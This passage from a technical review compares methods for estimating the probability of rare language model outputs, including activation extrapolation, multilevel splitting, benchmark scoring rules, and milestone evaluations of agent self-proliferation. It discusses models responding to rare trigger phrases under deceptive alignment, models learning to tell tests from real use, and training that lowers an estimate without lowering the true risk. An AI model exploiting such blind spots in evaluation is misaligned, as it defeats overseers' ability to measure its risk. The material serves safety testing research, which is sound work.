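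n ≈ p^(−1/(α+β)²).

With no split, α + β = 1 and the exponent is −1. With an even split, α + β = √2 and the exponent is −1/2.

The average number of successful combinations is n²p in all three cases, or about 4.3 with 65,536 samples at p = 10⁻⁹. With no split, a single sample with a > 6 succeeds in combination with all 65,536 values of b. But 99.993% of runs contain no such sample and return zero, so combining parts from different prompts gives no advantage over naive sampling. With an even split, the successes come from many different values of a and b, so most runs contain some.

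The budget of 65,536 samples is enough for the even split but not for the uneven one, which needs 100,000. An even split is hard to get in a real model because b has 511 dimensions and a has only one, so for most choices of d, b would have far more influence on the output. Wu and Hilton say informally that d should be about 256 times as important as an average direction, which is why they point it at the acceptance region.

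Wu's thesis discusses splitting the activation into k parts instead of two, which would produce nᵏ synthetic samples, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for three parts. But the sorting method works only with two parts, one of which is a single number, and more parts would require more independence assumptions. Wu also tried fitting a Gaussian to one of the two parts, which allows a non-zero estimate even when no combination reaches S, but this performed worse than ordinary QLD.

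### Uncorrelated parts can depend on each other

Whitening removes correlation, which measures only the linear relationship between two quantities. If the activations were jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated parts would also be independent. Under other distributions they may still be dependent, and assuming independence can then make the probability estimate too high or too low.

Suppose that half of the time a is +√2 or −√2 and b is 0, and the other half a is 0 and b is +√2 or −√2, with both signs equally likely. Both parts have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. The total a + b is never more than √2, so the event a + b > 2 has probability 0. But a is +√2 in a quarter of the samples, and b is +√2 in another quarter. QLD would combine the two parts independently, so 1/16 of its synthetic samples would have a total of 2√2, and its estimate would be 1/16 instead of 0.

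Now suppose that both parts are 0 in 99% of samples. In the remaining 1%, each is +10 or −10, with independent signs. They are again uncorrelated with variance 1. The event a + b > 15 happens when both are +10, which has probability 1/400. But each part is +10 in only 1 sample in 200, so QLD would estimate 1/40,000, a hundred times too low.

More samples do not fix either error. In the first example, the estimate approaches 1/16 as n grows. Similarly, when Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more than 65,536 samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, while still worse than that of the importance sampling methods. They attributed the remaining error to the independence assumption, since enough samples would remove the error from an uneven split.

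Parulekar and Liu found that, on their models, QLD's estimates were too high overall, especially for the rarest tokens. They attribute this to the activations, in which a few dimensions take extreme values and large values are more common than in a Gaussian. A cautious tester may prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, but the second example above shows that the recombination itself doesn't guarantee an overestimate.

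Like GLD, QLD is also limited to recombining parts that occurred in the sample. If a trigger phrase produces a component of the activation that no ordinary prompt produces, no combination of sampled parts will contain it. This matters for deceptive alignment, where a model might respond to a clue that appears in very few prompts. A low QLD estimate indicates that the ordinary variation in activations rarely combines to produce the target output, but it doesn't rule out a separate mechanism that produces it.

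### Other methods that use internal representations

Parulekar and Liu replaced the recombination step with staged sampling from a distribution fitted to the whitened activations. Their default distribution makes extreme values more likely than a Gaussian does, but still treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent. They acknowledge the independence assumption, but argue that their method makes the approximation explicit, so a tester can examine it and substitute a better one.

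Eshra and colleagues group this work with two other 2026 papers, *SCARCE* and *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, as attempts to learn representations that isolate rare events. They object that existing methods often rely on a model's internal representations. This reliance limits who can use QLD and Parulekar and Liu's method, because a tester who can only send prompts and read answers has no activations to fit.

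Like ITGIS and MHIS, QLD is limited to single-token behaviours, because the acceptance region is a set of linear inequalities in one activation only for those behaviours. Wu's thesis points out that the model and the judge together form one large computation. For whole answers, a tester could therefore in principle fit a distribution to the judge's final activation, but the independence assumption would still need to hold there.

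### Lowering the estimate by training

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's experiments. They remained interested in activation extrapolation mainly because developers could use gradient descent to adjust the model's parameters and make the estimate smaller, provided the estimate is a differentiable function of those parameters.

With importance sampling, only triggering prompts contribute to the estimate. Lowering the estimate means finding those prompts and training the model to respond to them differently, which is essentially adversarial training. If the search finds no triggering prompts, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on. Wu's thesis also raises the concern that adversarial training may only teach a model to tell artificial test inputs from real ones.

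An activation-based estimate can be above zero even when nobody has found a triggering prompt, so it can still guide training. With GLD, training could reduce the estimated probability by lowering the target token's logit relative to the highest logit on ordinary prompts, or by making the difference between them less variable. Wu and Hilton compare this with latent adversarial training, in which developers look for harmful changes to a model's activations instead of its inputs. That method can also work when searching over inputs is hard.

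This plan has two problems. QLD's estimate is a count of combinations, which changes in jumps as the parameters change. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and developers would need a smooth substitute. More seriously, training might exploit the estimator's errors. In the second example above, a and b are rarely large, but when one is large the other is too, and QLD underestimates the event's probability a hundredfold. Training that pushed a model's activations towards this pattern could lower the estimate without changing the true probability.

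Wu's thesis tests whether calculated estimates can guide training at all, on a much simpler problem. Each network has fewer than 100 parameters, takes a short list of random numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The goal is to improve accuracy, which poses the same difficulty as QLD's count because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every sampled answer the same. Developers normally avoid this by training on cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability.

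For lists of three numbers, Wu could calculate the exact accuracy from the geometry of the problem. Training one network on this calculation raised its accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, a gain of 1.58 percentage points over cross-entropy training. Training on a smoothed version of accuracy, computed from random samples, raised it by 0.93 points.

For lists of four to eight numbers, Wu used an approximation called Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning. It divides the possible inputs into regions, represents each region by a Gaussian, and keeps only the 10,000 most probable regions as it works through the network. Across 16 network sizes, training on this estimate usually gave higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy alone, but training on the smoothed accuracy usually did even better. An estimator can be useful for training even when its absolute values are wrong. On one network, the estimate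 was many percentage points too low throughout training, but the true accuracy rose along with it.

These results are encouraging for the general idea but provide little evidence about rare outputs, because accuracy is easy to measure by sampling and none of the training runs tried to lower the probability of a rare event. In a further test by Wu, training worked less well when the method kept fewer regions. Wu suggests this happened because improving the largest regions made the smaller ones worse. This may be a problem for rare outputs, since a behaviour that occurs once in a billion prompts could lie entirely within the regions that such a method discards.

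## Can a rare event be reached through a chain of more common ones?

Multilevel splitting estimates p in stages, whereas importance sampling and activation extrapolation try to estimate it in a single step. The tester picks a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the target behaviour and measures how often samples pass a first threshold. The next stage measures how often those samples go on to pass a higher threshold, and so on up to the event itself. At each stage, passing the next threshold is common enough to measure with a modest sample.

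### A product of conditional probabilities

Write s(x) for the score, and suppose the target behaviour occurs when s(x) ≥ 0. For thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)].

This identity is exact, because a sample can't pass a high threshold without also passing the lower ones. Naive sampling gives the first factor. Each later factor needs samples from D restricted to inputs above the previous threshold, and the algorithm makes these out of the survivors of the previous stage:

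1. Draw N samples from D, known as particles, and compute their scores. Start the running estimate at 1.
2. Set the next threshold at the score that the top 10% of particles reach, or at 0 if that score is above 0.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles at or above the threshold. If the threshold is 0, stop and report the result.
4. Discard the particles below the threshold, and copy random survivors until there are N particles again.
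5. Move every particle with many Metropolis–Hastings steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. Return to step 2.

Without step 5, the new population would be about ten copies of each survivor and contain no new information. The moves in that step spread the copies over the region above the threshold.

For example, a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5 with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The thresholds would settle near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, each cutting the probability by a factor of ten. About 29% of the particles above 4.75 also exceed 5, so the estimate is 10⁻⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Unlike importance sampling, this method doesn't require the tester to guess a good proposal distribution.

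### What nine levels cost

Suppose p = 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine factors of 0.1, each estimated from 1,000 independent samples. The relative variance of each estimate is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. If the estimates are independent, their relative variances approximately add, so the product has a relative variance of about 0.081 and a relative error of about 28%. Naive sampling would need 1/(0.081 × 10⁻⁹), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ draws, to match that error.

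The error of splitting also grows slowly as the event gets rarer. At p = 10⁻¹⁸, splitting would need 18 levels and have a relative error of about 40%, while naive sampling would need a billion times as many draws to keep its error the same.

These figures leave out the moves, which account for most of the computation. If each particle takes 1,000 steps per level, eight rounds of moves require about 8 million score evaluations. That is still about 1,500 times less computation than naive sampling, but only if 1,000 steps are enough to make the copies nearly independent of each other.

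### From particle physics to neural networks

Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951, in a paper on how particles pass through material. Structural engineers have used a version called Subset Simulation for more than two decades. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied the method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They estimated the probability that a small random change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. Their score was the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the right one.

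They first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already determined that 172 of 500 properties could be violated by some input and that the rest could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, while naive sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed the eight rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a naive run about 3 minutes. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, the splitting estimates agreed with naive sampling where the event was common enough for naive sampling to estimate.

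When no violation exists, the threshold never reaches 0 and the basic algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore chose a minimum probability and returned zero once the running estimate fell below it. This zero is weaker evidence than a zero from naive sampling, because the rule of three assumes independent samples and these particles descend from a few common ancestors.

In theory, the estimate is unbiased if the score is continuous and the moves sample perfectly at each level. In practice, the moves sample imperfectly, and the resulting bias depends on the settings. Keeping more than 10% of the particles at each level should reduce the variance, but Webb and colleagues found that it introduced bias, mostly for the rarest events.

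### When the score does not lead to the failures

Splitting works best when samples just below a threshold resemble those just above it. Suppose the target token can get the highest logit in two ways. Gradual changes in wording can raise its logit above the others, with a total probability of 10⁻⁹. Or the prompt can contain a particular phrase, which happens with probability 10⁻⁶ and makes the model output the token, although prompts with only part of the phrase get ordinary scores.

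Splitting would estimate this probability correctly if its moves were perfect. Prompts with the phrase pass every threshold, so their share of the population grows about tenfold per level. They would be about 1 particle in 1,000 after three levels and 1 in 10 after five, and the estimate would be near 10⁻⁶. But a walk that changes one token at a time is unlikely to assemble the phrase, because each partial step doesn't change the score. Most runs would follow the gradual route and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁹. Repeated runs would give similar estimates, so the spread between them would not reveal the error.

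Importance sampling has the same problem when its proposal distribution misses a region of failures. Splitting doesn't require designing a proposal distribution, but it still needs a score that rises on the way to most of the failures, and moves that can follow the score upward. The methods below differ mainly in where they get the score and the moves.

### Splitting in activation space

Small random steps suit images because a pixel can change slightly, but a token can only be replaced by another token. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by changing activations instead of prompts. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), estimates the same single-token probabilities as QLD, under argmax decoding.

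The score of an activation is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The method takes activations from just before the model's final normalisation step and whitens them, as QLD does. To score a whitened activation u, it undoes the whitening, applies the normalisation and multiplies by the matrix that produces logits. Each score takes little compute because no earlier layer has to run.

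The moves also need a probability distribution over activations, and nobody has a formula for the real one. Parulekar and Liu substitute a fitted distribution π, which they call a prior. They use 65,536 activations from ordinary prompts to whiten the space, then model each of the 512 whitened coordinates as an independent Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom. This distribution is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but has heavier tails. A draw from it exceeds 5 about once in 500 times, compared with once in 3.5 million for a standard Gaussian.

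The particles start as real activations. At each level, the algorithm moves them with Langevin steps, which combine a push along a gradient with random noise:

u′ = u + h ∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ.

Here h is the step size and ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The gradient comes from the fitted distribution, so it pulls particles back towards typical activations. It does not depend on the target token, and only the rising thresholds move the population towards the event. For one coordinate, the pull is −6u/(5 + u²). At u = 5 this is −1, compared with −5 for a standard Gaussian, so the fitted distribution's heavier tails make it easier for a particle to stay at an extreme value.

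The algorithm then rejects a suggested activation u′ if its score is below the current threshold. Otherwise it applies the usual Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the population distributed according to π above the threshold. During the first 126 of the 900 steps at each level, the algorithm also adjusts h so that it accepts about 57% of suggestions, a rate recommended on theoretical grounds for this kind of move.

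With 2,000 particles, each level takes 1.8 million proposed moves. Estimating one token's probability takes 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD, and about three to seven times as long as with ITGIS or MHIS.

Parulekar and Liu chose these components by testing alternatives on 100 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, large enough for naive sampling to measure. Replacing the Student-t distribution with a Gaussian raised the tuning loss, their measure of error, by a median factor of 5.12. Replacing Langevin moves with a plain random walk raised it by a median factor of 2.10, even with twice as many steps.

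### What a fitted distribution can get wrong

GA-AMLS estimates how often activations drawn from π would produce the target token. If π differs from the distribution of real activations, the estimate will be wrong even with perfect sampling.

The weight of the tails matters most. In a test on the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu varied the degrees of freedom and counted estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. On "hex", the hardest of the three input distributions they tried, this happened for none of the 12 target tokens with three degrees of freedom, one with the default five, six with ten, and 11 with a Gaussian. The choice made much less difference on the other two distributions, so no single setting is clearly right for every D.

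The independence assumption may matter too. When Parulekar and Liu let the coordinates share a common tail, so that several could be extreme together, the one severe underestimate on hex disappeared. This change is in the expected direction, but a single token is little evidence.

They also checked whether slow movement of the particles could explain the underestimates. A particle's score became nearly unrelated to its earlier values within tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 available, so they attribute the underestimates to the fitted distribution instead. This check rules out particles that are stuck in place, but there could still be a separate region that no particle ever entered.

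Like QLD, this method may also overestimate the probability by counting activations that give the target token the highest logit but that no text produces. Conversely, π may give far too little probability to activations that only a rare trigger phrase produces. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommend combining the estimates with tests on real inputs, and do not present the estimates as certified bounds.

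### Splitting with black-box access

Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to whole answers from models that the tester can only query. Their framework, RARETRAP, estimates the probability of two kinds of waste, over-generation and degenerate repetition. In most of their tests, over-generation means an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They score repetition by how few of the answer's two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct. Both behaviours have a natural score, because an answer can be somewhat long or somewhat repetitive.

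The difficulty is again how to make small moves between prompts. RARETRAP represents each prompt by a vector z of 200 independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a fixed procedure turns z into text using a second language model, the surrogate. For each of 40 positions ℓ in the prompt, it computes

e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z,

and picks the token whose embedding (the vector that represents it inside the surrogate) is closest to e_ℓ(z). Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, Q maps the 200 numbers into the embedding space, and R_ℓ is a rotation specific to the position. The procedure draws Q and the rotations at random once, then keeps them fixed. A small change in z may replace some tokens and leave the others alone, so a walk over z becomes a walk over prompts.

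The sampler uses Subset Simulation with 1,000 prompts per level. It keeps the 100 with the highest scores and starts a walk from each. To propose a move, it adds a random amount to each coordinate of z and accepts or rejects each change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule for a standard Gaussian. It then sends the resulting prompt to the target model. If the new answer scores below the current threshold, the walk stays where it was. Nine steps from each of the 100 starting points produce 900 new prompts, so each extra level requires 900 queries.

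For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. At the fourth level, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 queries. The same number of naive samples would contain about one such answer on average. The table gives the over-generation results for all 12 models with the same surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B.

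| Target model | Intermediate thresholds (tokens) | Queries | Estimated probability of at least 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | none | 200 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 200 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | none | 200 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,839 | 1,900 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7,070 | 1,900 | 0.072 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,425 | 1,900 | 0.018 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1,336 | 1,900 | 0.016 |
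| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 3,706 | 1,900 | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 637; 1,267 | 2,800 | 0.0093 |
| Qwen3-14B | 330; 562 | 2,800 | 0.0039 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 2,035; 3,652 | 2,800 | 0.0013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | 878; 1,719; 8,118 | 3,700 | 0.00034 |

Three models needed no splitting, because at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produced the behaviour in each. The ten open-weight models ran with greedy decoding. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their providers' default random sampling, so their estimates reflect randomness in the answers as well as in the prompts. In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up the budget and the user would have received no text.

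These probabilities apply to an artificial prompt distribution D. The prompts are 40-token strings that the procedure selects by geometry, regardless of meaning, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of those in Claude Sonnet 4.6's first level. Changing the surrogate changes D, sometimes drastically. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the over-generation probability was 0.545 when the model acted as its own surrogate and 0.0093 with Qwen3-0.6B. For Qwen3-14B, increasing the prompt length from 20 to 80 tokens also lowered the estimate from 0.010 to 0.00086. Eshra and colleagues say their estimates are for comparing models under a common distribution and do not predict how often real users will see the behaviour.

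The average of five RARETRAP runs fell inside the 95% interval from naive sampling in each of the four settings used to check the method, two for each behaviour. The accuracy claims cover only the range of probabilities in that comparison, which is sensible, since none of the published estimates is below 10⁻⁴.

Single runs may be less precise than the ideal formula implies. With Qwen3-14B and the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, the estimate was 0.0039 for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and 0.0076 for answers of at least 32,768. Every answer that reaches the higher limit also reaches the lower one, so under a single D the true probability can't rise with the limit. The ideal formula gives a relative error of only about 14% for the first estimate. Sampling error or a new random draw of Q and the rotations could explain the increase.

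Ties are also a problem, because many prompts can produce answers of the same length. In one setting with a smaller vector z, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and Eshra and colleagues reported no probability.

### Learning a score from known failures

Harmfulness has no obvious equivalent of answer length. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-made score with a learned one. They take a network's internal representations of labelled normal and failing inputs, then score new inputs by how close their representations are to those of the failing ones. Subset Simulation then runs on this score as usual.

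A region of high scores won't match the true failures exactly, so their language model experiments correct for the mismatch. Let A be the event that the score passes a chosen limit. Then

p = Pr[A] × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of A that consists of true failures and recall is the share of true failures that fall in A. If Pr[A] is 10⁻⁴, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.5, then p is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

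Wang and colleagues tested this on jailbreak attempts, using the internal representations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They mixed adversarial users into a mostly harmless population. When at least 1 in 1,000 users were adversarial, the estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average. This is good agreement with the reference sample, but the references themselves were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the estimates may not be accurate to within 2.6%.

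They also derive a bound on how far the running estimate can rise above the corresponding probability. The bound holds even if the tester stops early, provided that the estimate for each level is not too high on average. This protects against false alarms, but a tester worried about missing a group of failures needs a guarantee that the estimate is not far too low.

The need for labelled failures is the larger restriction. Recall is the share of all failures that the score captures, and a labelled set can't represent a kind of failure that nobody has found.

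### Milestones for agent tasks

Evaluators of AI agents break long tasks into stages for the same reason. An agent that must complete several milestones in a row may never finish the whole task in testing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes how Phuong and colleagues (2024) used this approach for tasks related to self-proliferation, an agent's ability to spread copies of itself. For each milestone, they prepared a starting state as if the agent had completed the earlier ones, then ran the agent ten times from that state.

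One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 unguided runs, ten at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues gave each milestone's success probability an independent uniform prior, updated it on that milestone's ten failures, and multiplied the four probabilities to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. The upper end of their one-sided 97.5% credible interval for that chance was below 1 in 2,700.

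Forty failed attempts at the whole task, with a single uniform prior, would lower the bound only to about 9%. Part of the improvement from using milestones comes from the priors. Before any run, independent uniform priors on four milestones put the average chance of success at 1/16, and eight milestones would put it at 1/256. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also points out that a credible bound, unlike a confidence bound, does not limit how often the procedure is wrong for a fixed true probability.

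Splitting starts each level from samples that passed the previous one. In the milestone method, evaluators write the starting states themselves, and these may not resemble the states an agent would reach on its own. Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the rate at which agents complete the whole task.

Suppose, for example, that an agent picks a workable plan in half of its runs and then passes each of four milestones with probability 0.8. Its other runs always fail. The agent completes the task with probability 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. If it has to choose a new plan at every prepared state, it passes each milestone 40% of the time, and the estimate is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. This is too low because the method doesn't account for the workable plan that an agent must already have if it passed the first milestone.

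Starting each milestone from the agent's own successful runs would preserve that information. But this requires some successful runs to copy, and in "Implement paper" neither model got past the first milestone.

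## Which estimates are most accurate when the true probability is known?

Wu and Hilton gave each method a small number of model runs and compared its estimates with the true probability, which they found using a far larger run of naive sampling. Importance sampling was the most accurate. When Parulekar and Liu rescored the methods two years later, importance sampling ranked last, mostly because they treated zero estimates differently.

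### The benchmark

The models are three small transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Wu and Hilton paired each with eight input distributions, all of which draw every token independently. The Alignment Research Center describes four of them: "hex" produces strings of hexadecimal characters, "colon" produces Python tokens ending in a colon, "english" produces unrelated English words, and "caps" produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation.

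For each of the 24 combinations, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random prompts and counted how often it output each token. They then chose up to 256 target tokens at random from those with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to about 2¹⁶ model runs to estimate these probabilities. With that many runs, naive sampling has only a 48% chance of producing even a token with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, so its estimate is zero for most of the tokens.

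### Scoring an estimate

Squared error is a poor score for such small numbers. A tenfold overestimate costs 100 million times as much at p = 10⁻⁵ as at p = 10⁻⁹, so the rarest tokens would hardly count. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 0 when the estimate is exact. It depends only on the ratio of p to p̂, not on how rare the event is. A tenfold overestimate gives a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4, and a tenfold underestimate gives 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. For thousandfold errors, the losses are 5.9 and 992, respectively.

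The Itakura–Saito loss comes from a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule sets a penalty based on the forecast and whether the event happened. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls a rule proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability. Here the penalty for a forecast x is 1/x + ln x if the event happens and ln x if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is p/x + ln x, which is smallest at x = p. The loss is the forecast's expected penalty minus this minimum.

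Whether a scoring rule is proper matters most when the forecaster is unsure. Suppose a tester thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The chance that the next query triggers the behaviour is the average of the two, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and this estimate also minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Squared error in the logarithm of p, another common choice, is not proper. The estimate that minimises it in expectation is the midpoint on a log scale, 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times lower than the average.

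### The fitted correction

An estimate of zero has infinite Itakura–Saito loss, and the importance sampling methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each estimate before scoring it, replacing x with

a·xᶜ + b.

They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each method, model and input distribution. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, scoring each token with constants fitted to all the other tokens.

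The correction makes zero estimates usable by turning each zero into b. Suppose a method gives the exact answer for tokens with p = 10⁻⁶ and zero for tokens with p = 10⁻⁸. Setting a = 1, c = 1 and b = 10⁻⁸ turns the zeros into the right answer and changes the other estimates by only 1%, so the loss falls from infinity to almost zero. The correction also removes consistent errors. If every estimate is 500 times too high, setting a to 1/500 gives a perfect score.

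The corrected score therefore measures how well a method distinguishes more likely tokens from less likely ones when fitted constants are used to convert its output to a probability. Outside a benchmark, a tester can't make the same correction, because choosing the constants requires the true probabilities of other rare outputs. The tester could fit them on outputs common enough to measure, but b would then reflect how common those outputs are.

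### Results with the correction

The table gives the average corrected loss over the eight distributions. The first row is the loss from giving every token the same well-chosen probability. Alignment Research Center treats this loss as the score of naive sampling, because the correction would turn nearly all of naive sampling's zeros into b.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
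| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ITGIS and MHIS, which search for prompts that trigger the behaviour, beat QLD on all three models, but their scores are still not very good. After the correction has removed any consistent error, the best method for each model has an average loss of about 1.4, which is the loss for a single estimate that is ten times too high or 3.7 times too low.

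The gaps between methods change with model size. Compared with the constant, ITGIS reduced the loss by 45% on the one-layer model but only 27% on the four-layer model. QLD's reduction fell from 32% to 18%, while MHIS's rose from 38% to 44%. Wu and Hilton's explanation, interactions between tokens, fits ITGIS's decline but doesn't obviously explain QLD's, because QLD doesn't model the prompt. Three tiny models are weak evidence of a trend, and Cao and colleagues later found that MHIS's estimates were far from the true values on GPT-2.

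Averages over input distributions hide a lot of variation. When an audience member asked about the wide spread in QLD's scores, Hilton said some distributions may be much harder than others.

Hilton said that, overall, black-box methods are "kind of in the lead". He added that "black-box" is a loose label, because the importance sampling methods use the model's gradients and QLD uses only its last layer. The result disappointed the Alignment Research Center, which is more interested in methods that exploit a model's internals. The lead may be larger than the results show, because the center's researchers didn't try more advanced sampling methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, that might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS.

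An error in the code, however, probably made the table understate QLD's accuracy somewhat. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's search for the shortest accepting vector treated some inequalities as violated when the vector only just satisfied them. Fixing this made QLD more accurate.

### Scoring the raw estimates

Parulekar and Liu object that the correction assumes knowledge that no tester would have. Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, leaves the estimates alone and gives zero a large but finite cost. The loss for one token is

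B(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth over every value t between the truth and the estimate, weighted by (t + ε)^(−α). This weight grows as t approaches zero. Underestimates cover smaller values of t than overestimates do, so a larger α increases their relative penalty. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0.

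To average over tokens, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α−2), which makes a tenfold error cost nearly the same at every level of rarity. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting α = 1.5 makes the loss symmetric. If the estimate is off by a factor of m in either direction, the weighted loss is then

2(√m + 1/√m − 2).

| Size of error | Cost at α = 1.5, either direction | Cost at α = 2, too high | Cost at α = 2, too low |
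|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100-fold | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000-fold | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

(These figures ignore the small effect of ε.)

Parulekar and Liu ran the same benchmark with the corrected QLD code and their own method, GA-AMLS, which uses multilevel splitting on activations. They developed GA-AMLS on four of the distributions and fixed its design before trying the other four. These are the average losses, where lower is again better:

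| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

### Why importance sampling fell to last place

At α = 2, Parulekar and Liu's score is almost the same as the one Wu and Hilton used, apart from the tiny ε, so the new loss function did not move importance sampling from first to last. The main difference is that Parulekar and Liu did not replace the zeros with a sensible guess.

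With Parulekar and Liu's value of ε for α = 1.5, a zero estimate gives a loss of about 30 at p = 10⁻⁹ and about 330 at p = 10⁻⁷. At α = 2, the losses are about 3,000 and 300,000. A modest share of zero estimates is therefore enough to produce the huge average losses for ITGIS and MHIS, even if their other estimates are accurate.

The exact size of these averages means little because it depends on ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the scores of the importance sampling methods fell steeply as ε grew. At every ε they tried, GA-AMLS kept its lead on the one-layer and four-layer models at α = 1.5. Parulekar and Liu also reused Wu and Hilton's temperature settings for ITGIS and MHIS. Retuning these for a score that penalizes estimates of zero so heavily might have improved both methods' results.

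Each ranking seems right for a different purpose. The corrected score is relevant to a tester who wants to know which of many outputs are most likely and has reference values to calibrate against, and importance sampling does best on that score. A tester with one output and no reference values has to use the raw estimate, and a zero from ITGIS or MHIS is then almost useless.

### QLD or GA-AMLS?

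Which activation method does better depends on α. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The two methods' average losses on the two-layer model were close because of the hex distribution, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had 66. Without hex, the two-layer averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. At α = 2, QLD had the lower loss in all 24 combinations.

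QLD does well at α = 2 because it usually overestimates. On colon with the one-layer model, it scored 5.3, the score it would get if every estimate were about 550 times too high. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they vary more between tokens, and some are far too low.

Changing α can reverse the ranking of two methods. In a made-up example, half of the first method's estimates are 100 times too high and half are 100 times too low, while the second method's estimates are always 500 times too high. Lower scores are better, so the first method ranks higher at α = 1.5, with 16 against 41, and the second ranks higher at α = 2, with 5.2 against 49.

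This is compatible with the scoring rule being proper. A proper rule guarantees only that the true probability gets the best expected score. It doesn't determine how two wrong estimates rank, and α = 2 strongly favours the higher one.

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on the use. They suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods and α between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a missed failure is worse than many false alarms. For such audits, they also suggest multiplying each token's loss by p^(−γ), with γ between 1 and 2, to give the rarest events more weight.

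That advice is reasonable, but a high α can give an uninformative estimate a good score. After 65,536 runs without a hit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale over the benchmark's range, using this bound as the estimate for every token would score about 5 at α = 2, which is lower than QLD's average on any of the three models. At α = 1.5 the same estimate would score about 88, so QLD and GA-AMLS improve on it by the symmetric measure.

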